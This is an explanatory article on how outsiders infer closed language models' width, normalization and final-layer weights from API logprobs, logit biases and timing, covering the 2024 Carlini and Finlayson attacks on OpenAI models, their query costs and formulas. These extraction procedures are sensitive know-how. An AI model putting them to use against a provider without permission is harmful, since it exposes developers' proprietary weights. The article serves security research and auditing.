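# Inferring the Architecture and Size of Closed Language Models from API Behavior

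## What do developers hide about a closed model, and what does its API show?

Large language models are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an *application programming interface* (API). A customer's program sends text, and the company runs the model, returns the answer and charges for it. A *closed model* is one that outsiders can only query in this way, because its developer does not publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and read its size and layout from the files. Researchers therefore test their methods on open-weight models before applying them to closed ones.

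Outsiders studying a closed model are mostly trying to infer a few numbers. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists width, depth and parameter count among them, and notes that these three together determine a model's running cost, memory needs and capability. Developers want to protect such numbers as trade secrets. Auditors and security researchers want them because they may have to characterize an unfamiliar model from its API alone.

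### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, and they process a request in much the same way. A program called the *tokenizer* first splits the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, all drawn from a fixed list called the *vocabulary*. LLaMA, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, while GPT-4's has about 100,000, according to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024).

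The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose fixed length is called the *hidden dimension*, or *width* (some authors write "embedding size"). The LLaMA models came in widths of 4,096, 5,120, 6,656 and 8,192. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from the other tokens and updates every vector without changing its length. The number of layers is the model's *depth*. The *parameter count* is the number of weights in the whole model. Most of them are in matrices inside the layers, and the sides of those matrices scale with the width, so in a standard transformer the count grows roughly with depth times the square of width.

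After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. These raw scores are *logits*. If h is the width and l the number of vocabulary entries, the matrix has l rows and h columns. In the smallest LLaMA model that makes 32,000 by 4,096, or about 131 million numbers, some 2% of its 7 billion weights. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

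p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all vocabulary entries j

Here T is the *temperature*, a setting for how random the choice of the next token is. If a model had only three tokens to choose from, "mat", "sofa" and "moon", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 2 the probabilities move closer together, and "moon" rises to 19%. At zero the formula is undefined, so the program takes the most likely token every time. At any other temperature it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it then appends the token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

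Two API features expose or alter this last step. Some APIs return a *logprob*, the natural logarithm of a token's probability (for "mat" at temperature 1, about −0.41). Some also let the customer set a *logit bias*, a number that the server adds to the logits of tokens the customer picks. Adding 1 to the logit of "moon" raises its probability from 9% to 21% and lowers that of "mat" from 67% to 58%, because the probabilities must add up to one. A customer who sees only the probability of "mat" can use this drop to infer something about "moon".

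### Experts, caches and other serving choices

In a *dense* model, every token passes through all the weights. In a *mixture of experts* (MoE), the model sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Google uses this design in Gemini 3 Pro. Its advantage, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), is that it separates a model's total capacity from the computation and serving cost of each token. An MoE model therefore has two sizes. Its *total parameters* are all its weights, and its *active parameters* are the share that any one token uses. NVIDIA's documentation page *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* lists 25.2 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters for an open-weight model built on Google's Gemma 4, so each token uses about 15% of the weights. An estimate of a closed model's "size" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies total or active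 parameters.

The servers answer a request in two stages. In *prefill* they process the whole prompt at once, and in *decode* they write the answer token by token. The *time to first token* is the delay between sending the request and receiving the first token. For a long prompt, this delay is mostly prefill, plus network and queueing time.

The servers keep a *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results for tokens they have already processed, so they don't have to recompute those results for every new token. With *prompt caching*, the provider reuses this cache when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, so the answer can start sooner.

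Providers also save money through *batching*, or processing several users' requests together on the same hardware. In *speculative decoding*, a method that uses little compute, often a much smaller model, drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them in one pass. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 reduces the memory needed for a model with 25.2 billion parameters from about 50 gigabytes to about 13.

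Techniques such as quantization and batching make it hard for an outsider to infer a model's size from its speed or price. A large model served efficiently can be as fast and as cheap to use as a smaller one served inefficiently.

### What developers withhold

Developers published much of this before GPT-4. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper, for example, listed the parameter count of each model in the family. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that the model was "Transformer-style" and that its training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but said the report "contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)". It also withheld the hardware, the amount of training computation and the method of building the dataset, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Carlini and colleagues take this to mean that such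 models are expensive to train and that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it. Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model in the same year.

By late 2026, developers no longer need to explain why they leave out a model's size and architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has a short section on how the company filters its data and uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. The section gives no parameter count, width, depth, expert layout or tokenizer, and does not mention that they are missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a similar section that describes the company's web crawler but gives none of the model's dimensions. The card's introduction does disclose one structural fact, that the two products have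 the same weights but different safeguards. The newsletter The Batch, in *Behold Mythos!*, listed parameter count and architecture as undisclosed for the previous generation.

Regulation has so far revealed facts other than model size. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form for the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI had to tick a range for the amount of each kind of training data, and it ticked the highest range for all four: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The form has no field for the model's size.

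Some developers disclose a little more. Google stated in its model card that Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture of experts and accepts up to a million tokens of input, but it gave neither the total nor the active parameter count. Google does publish the sizes of its open-weight models, where secrecy would achieve little because anyone can download a model and count its parameters. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2.3 to 31 billion parameters.

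*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, though part of that drop may have come from the team rewriting the indicators and making several of them stricter. Six of the companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size and architecture, according to the summary page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic's absence from that list does not mean that it had published a parameter count, because a company can score on other indicators in the category.

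### What an outsider can still observe

A provider that sells access to a closed model inevitably reveals some information about it. Customers see the text, the token counts on the bill, the price and, on some APIs, the logprobs as part of the product. Other information leaks through *side channels*, which are aspects of a system's behavior other than its intended output. The most obvious example is response time.

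| What the outsider observes | Hidden fact it bears on | What blurs the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Width, and the final matrix | Most providers now show few of them or none |
| Token counts | Tokenizer and vocabulary | The provider may count tokens that the customer never sees |
| Timing | Depth, parameter count, and serving choices such as prompt caching and speculative decoding | Network delay, batching, unknown hardware |
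| Price | Cost of serving, and through it the active parameters | Unknown profit margin |
| Run-to-run variation at temperature zero | Mixture-of-experts design, batching | Rounding differences on the hardware can cause it too |
| Text of the answers | Parameter count, through the facts a model remembers and the scores it gets on tests | Differences in training data and method |

Researchers differ in which of these signals they use. Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker who learns only from what the API returns, and explicitly excluded timing. Two years later, according to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial APIs returned the logprob of only the token the model chose and no longer accepted a logit bias. Ellis and colleagues used timing to make up for the lost information.

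The results also differ greatly in how much trust they deserve. The most trustworthy are exact recoveries confirmed by the developer, as when OpenAI agreed to check the 2024 results of Carlini and colleagues for some of its models. Statistical estimates with a tested error range are less certain. Ellis and colleagues tried their method on 32 open-weight models of known width and missed the width by 23% on average. The least trustworthy are guesses based on assumptions that nobody outside the company can verify. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates from price and speed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters in total, but says the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate depends on the markup OpenAI is assumed to charge.

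### An early estimate from benchmark scores

OpenAI withheld some information about model sizes even before GPT-4. Its GPT-3 paper gave the models' parameter counts, but the company sold access to four models named ada, babbage, curie and davinci without saying which sizes they were. In 2021 Leo Gao tried to match the names to the sizes in a post on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models.

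Gao's method needed only the models' answers and probabilities on standard tests. The GPT-3 paper gave test scores for eight models, from 124 million to 175 billion parameters. Gao ran the four API models through the group's own testing program on four of the same tests and matched each to the model in the paper with the closest scores. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage; the other three are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each cell below gives the API model's accuracy, followed by that of its match in the paper.

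| API model | Matched GPT-3 size | LAMBADA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350 million | 51.6 / 54.3 | 52.9 / 52.1 | 43.4 / 43.6 | 70.5 / 70.2 |
| babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4 / 63.6 | 59.0 / 58.7 | 54.5 / 54.7 | 75.5 / 75.1 |
| curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5 / 70.3 | 65.6 / 64.5 | 68.5 / 67.4 | 77.9 / 78.0 |
| davinci | 175 billion | 74.8 / 76.2 | 70.2 / 70.2 | 78.1 / 78.9 | 80.4 / 81.0 |

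The fit is good, though a single test could have misled Gao. On LAMBADA accuracy, curie is closer to the 2.7-billion-parameter model (67.1) than to the 6.7-billion one. But all four API models score 1.2 to 2.7 points below the models they were matched with on that test, which looks more like a difference in how the two teams ran it than in model size. Gao expected such discrepancies and also suspected that OpenAI was continually adjusting its API models. He called the result "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad". On the Hugging Face page for GPT-J, an open model from the same group, the developers also warn that scores from different sources may not be directly comparable.

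This estimate relied heavily on what Gao already knew. He could assume that the four models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so he only had to choose among eight sizes. The GPT-3 paper had no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so davinci's scores alone could not rule out a size of, say, 120 billion. OpenAI published no such family for GPT-4, and scores from another developer's models are a poor substitute because better data or training can lift a small model above an older, larger one. Gao's matches held up for at least the two smallest API models. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues extracted widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which match the widths the GPT-3 paper lists for its 350-million and 1.3-billion-parameter models.

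## How can output probabilities reveal a model's width?

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final matrix, W, by the last layer's output, the *hidden vector*. In LLaMA 7B, the 4,096 numbers in that vector determine 32,000 logits. The logits therefore cannot vary independently, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out the length of the hidden vector, which is the model's width.

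Suppose for now that an API returns every logit. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that did, so they first had to reconstruct the logits from logprobs and logit biases, but the argument about width is the same.

### Why the outputs fit in a small subspace

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry of the hidden vector by the matching entry of that token's row and adds the products. Three prompts might give the following.

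| Hidden vector | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (2, 5) | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |

The third list of logits equals 2.6 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, because the hidden vectors have the same relation and multiplying by W preserves it. Every possible hidden vector of this model is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every output is the corresponding combination of the first two outputs. The model's outputs therefore all lie in a two-dimensional plane within the four-dimensional space of lists of four numbers.

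An outsider can discover this from the logits alone and use it to predict missing logits. Someone who has the first two outputs and sees only the first two logits of a new one, 2 and 5, can solve for the multipliers, 2.6 and −0.2, and calculate the other two logits, 7 and −3. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) proposed this as a way to collect full outputs with far fewer queries.

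The general proof is short. With h for the width and l for the vocabulary size, as before, put n outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W G

where G has h rows and its n columns are the hidden vectors. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of either factor. W has only h columns, so the rank of Q is at most h. If W and G both have rank h, the rank of Q is exactly h.

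That last step fails if some column of W is a linear combination of the others, or if the hidden vectors for all the prompts lie in a smaller subspace. Carlini and colleagues consider both very unlikely, and only one model in their tests was an exception. Even when the step fails, the rank is still a lower bound on the width.

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) named the limit on rank the *softmax bottleneck* and treated it as a defect, long before anyone used it to study closed models. They considered a table of the true log-probabilities of every next token in every context. If the table's rank exceeds a model's width by more than one, the model must get the probabilities wrong in some context, however good its other layers are. They suspected that the rank for natural language is very high, possibly close to the vocabulary size of around 100,000, when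 typical widths were in the hundreds. They could not prove this, but they built a model that avoids the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. On a standard test, it reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 54.4, against 57.3 for a slightly larger conventional model.

Counting dimensions would not give the width of a model built that way, because averaging probabilities breaks the linear relation between outputs. The method therefore depends on developers keeping the ordinary final layer. Papers from 2026 still describe that layer as standard, though there is some pressure to change it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that it also harms training, because the correction signal for all l logits must pass back through only h dimensions. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, ran a causal test that did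 not establish such harm, and pointed out that the part of the signal that never reaches the hidden vector still trains the final layer. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second prediction pathway less subject to the bottleneck. If a closed model had such a pathway, the rank of its outputs might well exceed its width.

### Counting the dimensions

An outsider does not know h in advance, so the procedure has to find it:

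1. Send n different random prompts, with n larger than any plausible width, and record the logits.
2. Compute the singular values of the resulting matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Find the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. Its position in the list is the estimate of the width.

*Singular values* measure how far the outputs spread along a set of perpendicular directions. The rank equals the number of singular values above zero. The three toy outputs have singular values of 10.8, 3.9 and 0, so their rank is two.

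In practice the last singular value is never quite zero, because computers round. Suppose rounding turned the −3 in the toy table into −3.01. The third output would no longer be an exact combination of the first two, so the rank would strictly be three. But the singular values would be 10.8, 3.9 and about 0.002. The first is less than three times the second, while the second is nearly 2,000 times the third, so the third is clearly a rounding error. The width estimate is therefore a *numerical rank*, the number of singular values before the sharp drop.

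The drop in singular values appears only when the outsider collects more outputs than the model's width. With fewer, the outputs are normally all independent and every singular value is substantial. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 more outputs than the width were enough. The outsider can use logits for any fixed set of tokens larger than the width instead of the whole vocabulary, which makes the measurement much cheaper when each logit costs money. Corrupted outputs are a bigger danger than missing ones because each can add an independent direction and raise the estimate.

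APIs that reveal anything at all usually return logprobs, not logits. The logprob of a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for all tokens in that output:

log p(i) = z(i) − log Σ exp(z(j)), summed over all vocabulary entries j

For the first toy output this number is 3.42, so the logprobs are −2.42, −1.42, −0.42 and −4.42. The number changes from prompt to prompt, which can add a dimension. The raw logprobs of the three toy outputs have rank three, not two. Yang and colleagues had already proved that shifts of this kind change the rank by at most one, so a width estimate that ignored them would be off by at most one.

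Finlayson and colleagues avoid the error with the *centered log-ratio transform*, which subtracts from each logprob the average logprob over the vocabulary:

clr(i) = log p(i) − (1/l) Σ log p(j)

In the example, the log probabilities average −2.17, and subtracting that average leaves −0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and −2.25. These are the original logits minus their own average of 1.25, so the unknown number has canceled out. The three transformed outputs again have rank two.

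### Tests on open-weight models

Carlini and colleagues tried the procedure on six models whose widths anyone can look up.

| Model | True width | Extracted width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

Five of the six estimates are exact or off by one. With Pythia-1.4B, the number of significant singular values grew with every query up to 2,048 and then stopped, although the largest ratio occurred one place earlier. Finlayson and colleagues also tested smaller Pythia models, with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the known width each time.

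The method gives GPT-2 Small a width of 757, which is 11 short of the actual 768. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found only 757 independent directions at its default precision. All 768 appeared when they ran the model in 64-bit arithmetic, but the last dozen or so had far smaller singular values than the rest. (The precision at which they vanish is unclear, since the paper labels the extraction test as 32-bit and the plot of hidden vectors as 16-bit.) The model makes almost no use of 11 of its dimensions, and the method measures only the dimensions a model effectively uses. An outsider's only clue that the designers had chosen a different number would be that 757 is an unusual width.

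Quantization did not meaningfully blur the drop for LLaMA 7B, even though it adds rounding error. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width from the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

The singular values can also reveal how a model rescales the hidden vector just before multiplying it by W. Most models use either *LayerNorm* or *RMSNorm*. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, and then usually adds a learned constant vector that restores it. RMSNorm does not subtract the average. If the outsider subtracts the average output from every output, the constant vector cancels and the measured width of a LayerNorm model falls by one, while that of an RMSNorm model does not change. This test correctly separated GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, from LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also did not misclassify Gopher-7B,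 an unreleased Google DeepMind model that combines RMSNorm with added constants, as a LayerNorm model.

### Recovering the final layer

The calculation that produces the singular values also recovers the final layer, W, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix S. A *singular value decomposition* splits the matrix of outputs into three factors, Q = U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values. If only the h significant values are kept, U Σ has l rows and h columns and equals W S.

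The toy model shows what the unknown S means. Its first two outputs, written as columns, form a matrix with the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). This matrix differs from W, but a model with this final matrix and the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2.6, −0.2) would return exactly the same three lists of logits. An outsider who never sees the hidden vectors therefore cannot tell which of the two matrices the model uses.

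To check a recovered matrix against the real one, Carlini and colleagues computed the S that best aligned the two and measured the remaining error. The typical error per weight was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 on the six models, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix. The alignment could not have produced this fit by itself. For LLaMA 7B, it has only 4,096 adjustable numbers to match the 32,000 entries in each column of W.

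More queries would not remove the ambiguity, because different weights can produce identical outputs. Multiplying the output weights of every layer by a matrix, and both the input weights of every layer and W by its inverse, leaves every output unchanged. Normalization limits this to matrices that preserve lengths, such as rotations and reflections, because only then does transforming a vector before rescaling it to a fixed length give the same result as transforming it afterward. Carlini and colleagues proved that at least this much ambiguity always remains in common transformer designs. It amounts to about h²/2 unknown numbers, compared with h² for an arbitrary S.

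The larger ambiguity can, in principle, be reduced to the smaller one. Normalized hidden vectors lie on a sphere, which W stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Fitting the ellipse to the outputs reveals how W stretches space and leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. Carlini and colleagues showed that this works on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) then recovered, with high accuracy, the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64, and worked out what larger models would require.

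The number of outputs the attack needs grows with the square of the model's width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power. A width of 8,192 requires about 33.6 million outputs. These would cost more than $16 million at the September 2025 price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the fitting would take thousands of years on 64 processors. The time is a rough extrapolation from widths of 256 and below, but even a large error would not make the attack practical. By contrast, measuring a width of 8,192 takes only around 9,000 outputs.

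Quantization could in theory make it possible to identify the true W exactly. If every true weight is one of only 16 or 256 allowed values, nearly all candidate versions of W will contain values that are not allowed. Finding the right version is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known for all cases, though Carlini and colleagues note that particular cases might still be easy.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for some purposes, because S changes the matrix but not the subspace that its columns span. Two models almost never have the same subspace, so the subspace can serve as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues matched an output of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the exact training checkpoint that produced it, and ruled out the checkpoints just before and after. They suggest that customers could use this fingerprint to detect unannounced changes. If a model's logits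 change but its subspace doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

### Why the method stops at one layer

This works because the model's last step is linear. The layers before it contain attention, normalization and activation functions, which make them nonlinear, so a combination of their inputs does not produce the same combination of their outputs. Earlier researchers extracted entire small networks by making tiny changes to the input and measuring how the output changed. Such changes are impossible with a language model, whose input is a sequence of whole tokens, and those attacks also relied on a simpler activation function and far smaller networks. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

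Output rank therefore doesn't reveal depth, since a model with 20 layers and one with 100 have the same output rank if they have the same width. Width only partly constrains the parameter count. Larger models tend to be wider, and the two models in the table with a width of 4,096 both have about 7 billion parameters. But that pattern comes from dense models, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many more total parameters at the same width.

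### Low rank across longer sequences

The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines whether something similar holds for whole passages. The paper uses a table with a row for each *history* (a prompt) and a column for each pairing of a *future* (a possible continuation) with a next token. Each entry is the centered logit of that token after the history and the future, so a row describes the model's next-token predictions after one prompt followed by many possible continuations.

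Golowich and colleagues found that low-rank tables approximate this table well in each of the trained models they tested. The models had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and one of them, Mamba, is not a transformer. The architecture doesn't obviously force the table to have a low rank, because the width limits the rank only for each single future, and over thousands of futures these limits add up to far more than the number of rows.

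The singular values in these tables decline gradually, following a power law in which the i-th value is roughly proportional to i^(−α). For OLMo-7B, an open model, α is about 0.54. If α is above 0.5, a fixed rank is enough to reach a given accuracy however large the table grows; if it is below 0.5, the necessary rank grows with the table. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1B had an α of 0.37, so the structure appears during training. However, most trained models are only slightly above 0.5, and the fitted α tends to fall a little as the tables get larger, so extrapolating to all possible prompts is less secure than it looks from the curves.

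Without a sharp drop, the width can't be read off. The work does show how much of a model's behavior its logits expose. Golowich and colleagues generated continuations of a prompt by combining the model's logits on other prompts, even nonsensical ones made of shuffled tokens. These continuations matched the real model more closely than an earlier training checkpoint did. However, they first had to query the model on the target prompt to find the right combination. They expect a different model could supply the combination instead, but did not test this.

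They also proved that a model whose table has exactly rank d is equivalent to a much simpler machine, whose state is d numbers updated by a matrix that depends on the latest token. An outsider with access to logits could learn a close copy of that machine in a polynomial number of queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, a follow-up by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), extended the guarantee to tables that are only approximately low-rank, as those of real models are.

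The extension requires the approximation error to shrink quickly as the rank d increases, in proportion to 1/d raised to some large power. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the measured power was about 0.1, which means that halving the error requires a rank roughly a thousand times higher, so the guarantee doesn't yet cover real models. A simplified version of the algorithm learned from an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and at rank 4,000 it wrote readable but slightly odd sentences. Even a perfect copy of this kind would match the original's outputs without revealing its depth or parameter count.

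## What did researchers extract from OpenAI's models in 2024?

Counting dimensions takes thousands of logits from each of thousands of outputs. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned at most five logprobs for each token the model wrote, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000. Two research groups independently found the same way around this limit and published it that March. One group, Carlini and colleagues, was mostly from Google DeepMind and included one OpenAI researcher. The other, Finlayson and colleagues, was at the University of Southern California.

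Both groups relied on OpenAI's logit bias setting, which let customers add any number from −100 to 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens per request.

### Bringing hidden tokens into view

Suppose an outsider wants the logit of a token i that is too unlikely to be among the top five. A large enough bias B moves it into the top five, and the API then returns its logprob. This is not yet enough to work out the logit, because a logprob is the logit minus a number that depends on all the logits, and the bias has changed that number.

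The solution is to compare token i with a reference token R, usually the model's most likely token, which gets no bias and still makes the top five. If c is the unknown number, the API returns

y(i) = z(i) + B − c

y(R) = z(R) − c

Both logprobs come from the same response, so c is the same in both and subtraction removes it:

z(R) − z(i) = y(R) − y(i) + B

For example, suppose that with a bias of 10 on token i, the API returns logprobs of −0.313 for token i and −1.313 for R. Without the bias, R's logit is higher than token i's by −1.313 + 0.313 + 10 = 9, so R is about 8,100 (e^9) times as likely, and a list of the top five logprobs would probably not have included token i. Repeating this for other tokens gives every logit relative to R's. R's own logit remains unknown, but it only adds the same constant to every logit, and centering removes that constant.

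If the API returns five logprobs per response, one query can measure the logprobs of four hidden tokens and the reference token. Measuring the full output for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries, but measuring only the model's width takes far fewer.

Both groups also found a way to measure five tokens per query without the reference token, using the fact that all the probabilities add up to one. This worked worse in practice because a large bias gives the five chosen tokens nearly all the probability, and rounding destroys the tiny remainder that the calculation depends on. Carlini and colleagues had to repeat queries with different biases and needed more than twice as many queries as with the reference token.

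The researchers had more success with longer answers. They gave one token a bias large enough for the model to write it repeatedly, and gave four others a smaller bias that only brought them into the top five. Each repetition lengthens the text, creating a new prompt that reveals four more logits. One query with m repetitions therefore reveals as many logits as m separate queries. This also saves money, because each request to gpt-3.5-turbo carried about seven tokens of overhead.

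### Doing it with one logprob, or none

Morris, Zhao and colleagues had proposed using logit bias this way a few months earlier, in *Language Model Inversion* (2023). They wanted to reconstruct hidden prompts (the instructions a company places before a user's text) from a model's next-token probabilities. They needed the whole distribution, and they showed how to get it from an API that returns no probabilities.

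With the temperature at zero, their method searches for the smallest bias that makes the model output token i instead of its usual top token. That bias equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. If the gap is 9 and the search starts from a range of 0 to 100, biases of 50, 25 and 12.5 are enough, but 6.25 is not. Eight queries narrow the estimate of the gap to between 8.98 and 9.38.

Morris and colleagues tested the search on a copy of Llama 2 that they ran themselves, treating it as if it were behind an API. They also described a faster version that needs only about one query per token when the API returns two logprobs.

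The search is slow because it handles one token at a time. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that it needs 800,000 queries to recover one full output to a precision of one millionth, but they appear to have used a base-10 logarithm. Halving a range of 100 down to that precision takes 27 steps per token, or about 2.7 million queries in all.

Carlini and colleagues sped it up by biasing many tokens at once. If token k wins, its logit plus its bias must be at least as high as that of every other token in the group, so a single answer yields up to 300 inequalities. The program uses these inequalities to calculate a range for each logit, which it narrows with each new query. A query gives the most information when every token has a similar chance of winning, and choosing biases to achieve this improved both speed and precision.

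They also found a method for an API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 makes the top token slightly more likely, and the size of the change reveals the hidden token's probability p:

p = (exp(y − y′) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

Here y is the top token's logprob before the change and y′ its logprob after. In the earlier example with "mat", "sofa" and "moon", lowering "moon" by 1 raises the logprob of "mat" from −0.408 to −0.349, and the formula correctly gives 9% for "moon". But most tokens in a real vocabulary are far less likely. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the top logprob moves by only 0.0000006, so rounding obscures much of that change.

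Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by how many queries each used per logit and how many bits of the recovered logits matched the true ones, with each additional matching bit halving the error.

| Method | Logprobs the API must return | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tokens beside a reference | 5 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Five tokens, no reference | 5 | 0.64 | 11.5 |
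| Bias of −1 on one hidden token | 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Search, one token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Search, many tokens at once | None | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Same, with better-chosen biases | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best search without logprobs is more precise than two of the three methods that use them, though it needs about 15 times as many queries as the best of those. There is little room to improve it, because each answer identifies only the highest-scoring of about 300 tokens and so provides at most about 8 bits of information. If the logits are spread evenly over a range of 100, reaching 18 bits of precision takes at least 3 queries per logit.

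The approach remained usable after 2024. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) says OpenAI's API still offered a logit bias and the logprob of the most likely token, which together are enough to find any token's logprob by search.

### Widths that OpenAI confirmed

Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models that were available on January 1, 2024, chosen because OpenAI had given permission in advance. They used the method with four tokens alongside a reference token because it was the cheapest and most precise. OpenAI then confirmed that all five widths were exactly right.

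| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost of the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

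The researchers published only three of the five widths because OpenAI asked them to withhold those of the two GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI let them publish the widths of the other three models, which it had retired by then.

For ada and babbage, the group also recovered the final layer, up to the usual unknown matrix. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. The final layer makes up a larger share of a small model than of a big one. GPT-3 models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so ada's final layer has about 51 million weights, or 15% of the total if ada is the 350-million-parameter model. To keep the other three models' weights secure, the group did not extract their final layers and only estimated what it would cost. According to one sentence in the paper, the extraction worked on all five models, but the results table and the abstract contradict this.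 The group deleted all the data afterward.

When the researchers subtracted the average output from the same data, the measured widths of ada and babbage each fell by one, which means that both models use LayerNorm. This was expected, since GPT-3 took most of its architecture from GPT-2. The researchers could not run the test on the GPT-3.5 models because they had deleted those logprobs before thinking of it.

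The name babbage-002 suggests a successor to babbage, but the model is a quarter narrower, so outsiders can infer little from a model's name. The width of babbage-002 is also not a power of two, which matters for the other group's result.

### An unconfirmed width for gpt-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues studied a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo (0125) between February 1 and 19, 2024. The API gave slightly different logprobs when they repeated a query, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the gap between their logprobs to recognize which version of the output they were seeing. This left room for only three hidden tokens per query. They estimated that studying the model this way cost under $1,000.

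The researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggests a width of about 4,600. But they guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and 4,096 is the nearest one. They also reasoned that errors in the data, whether from their own code or OpenAI's, could only have raised the estimate. For example, if 504 of the outputs were corrupted, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have a width of 4,600.

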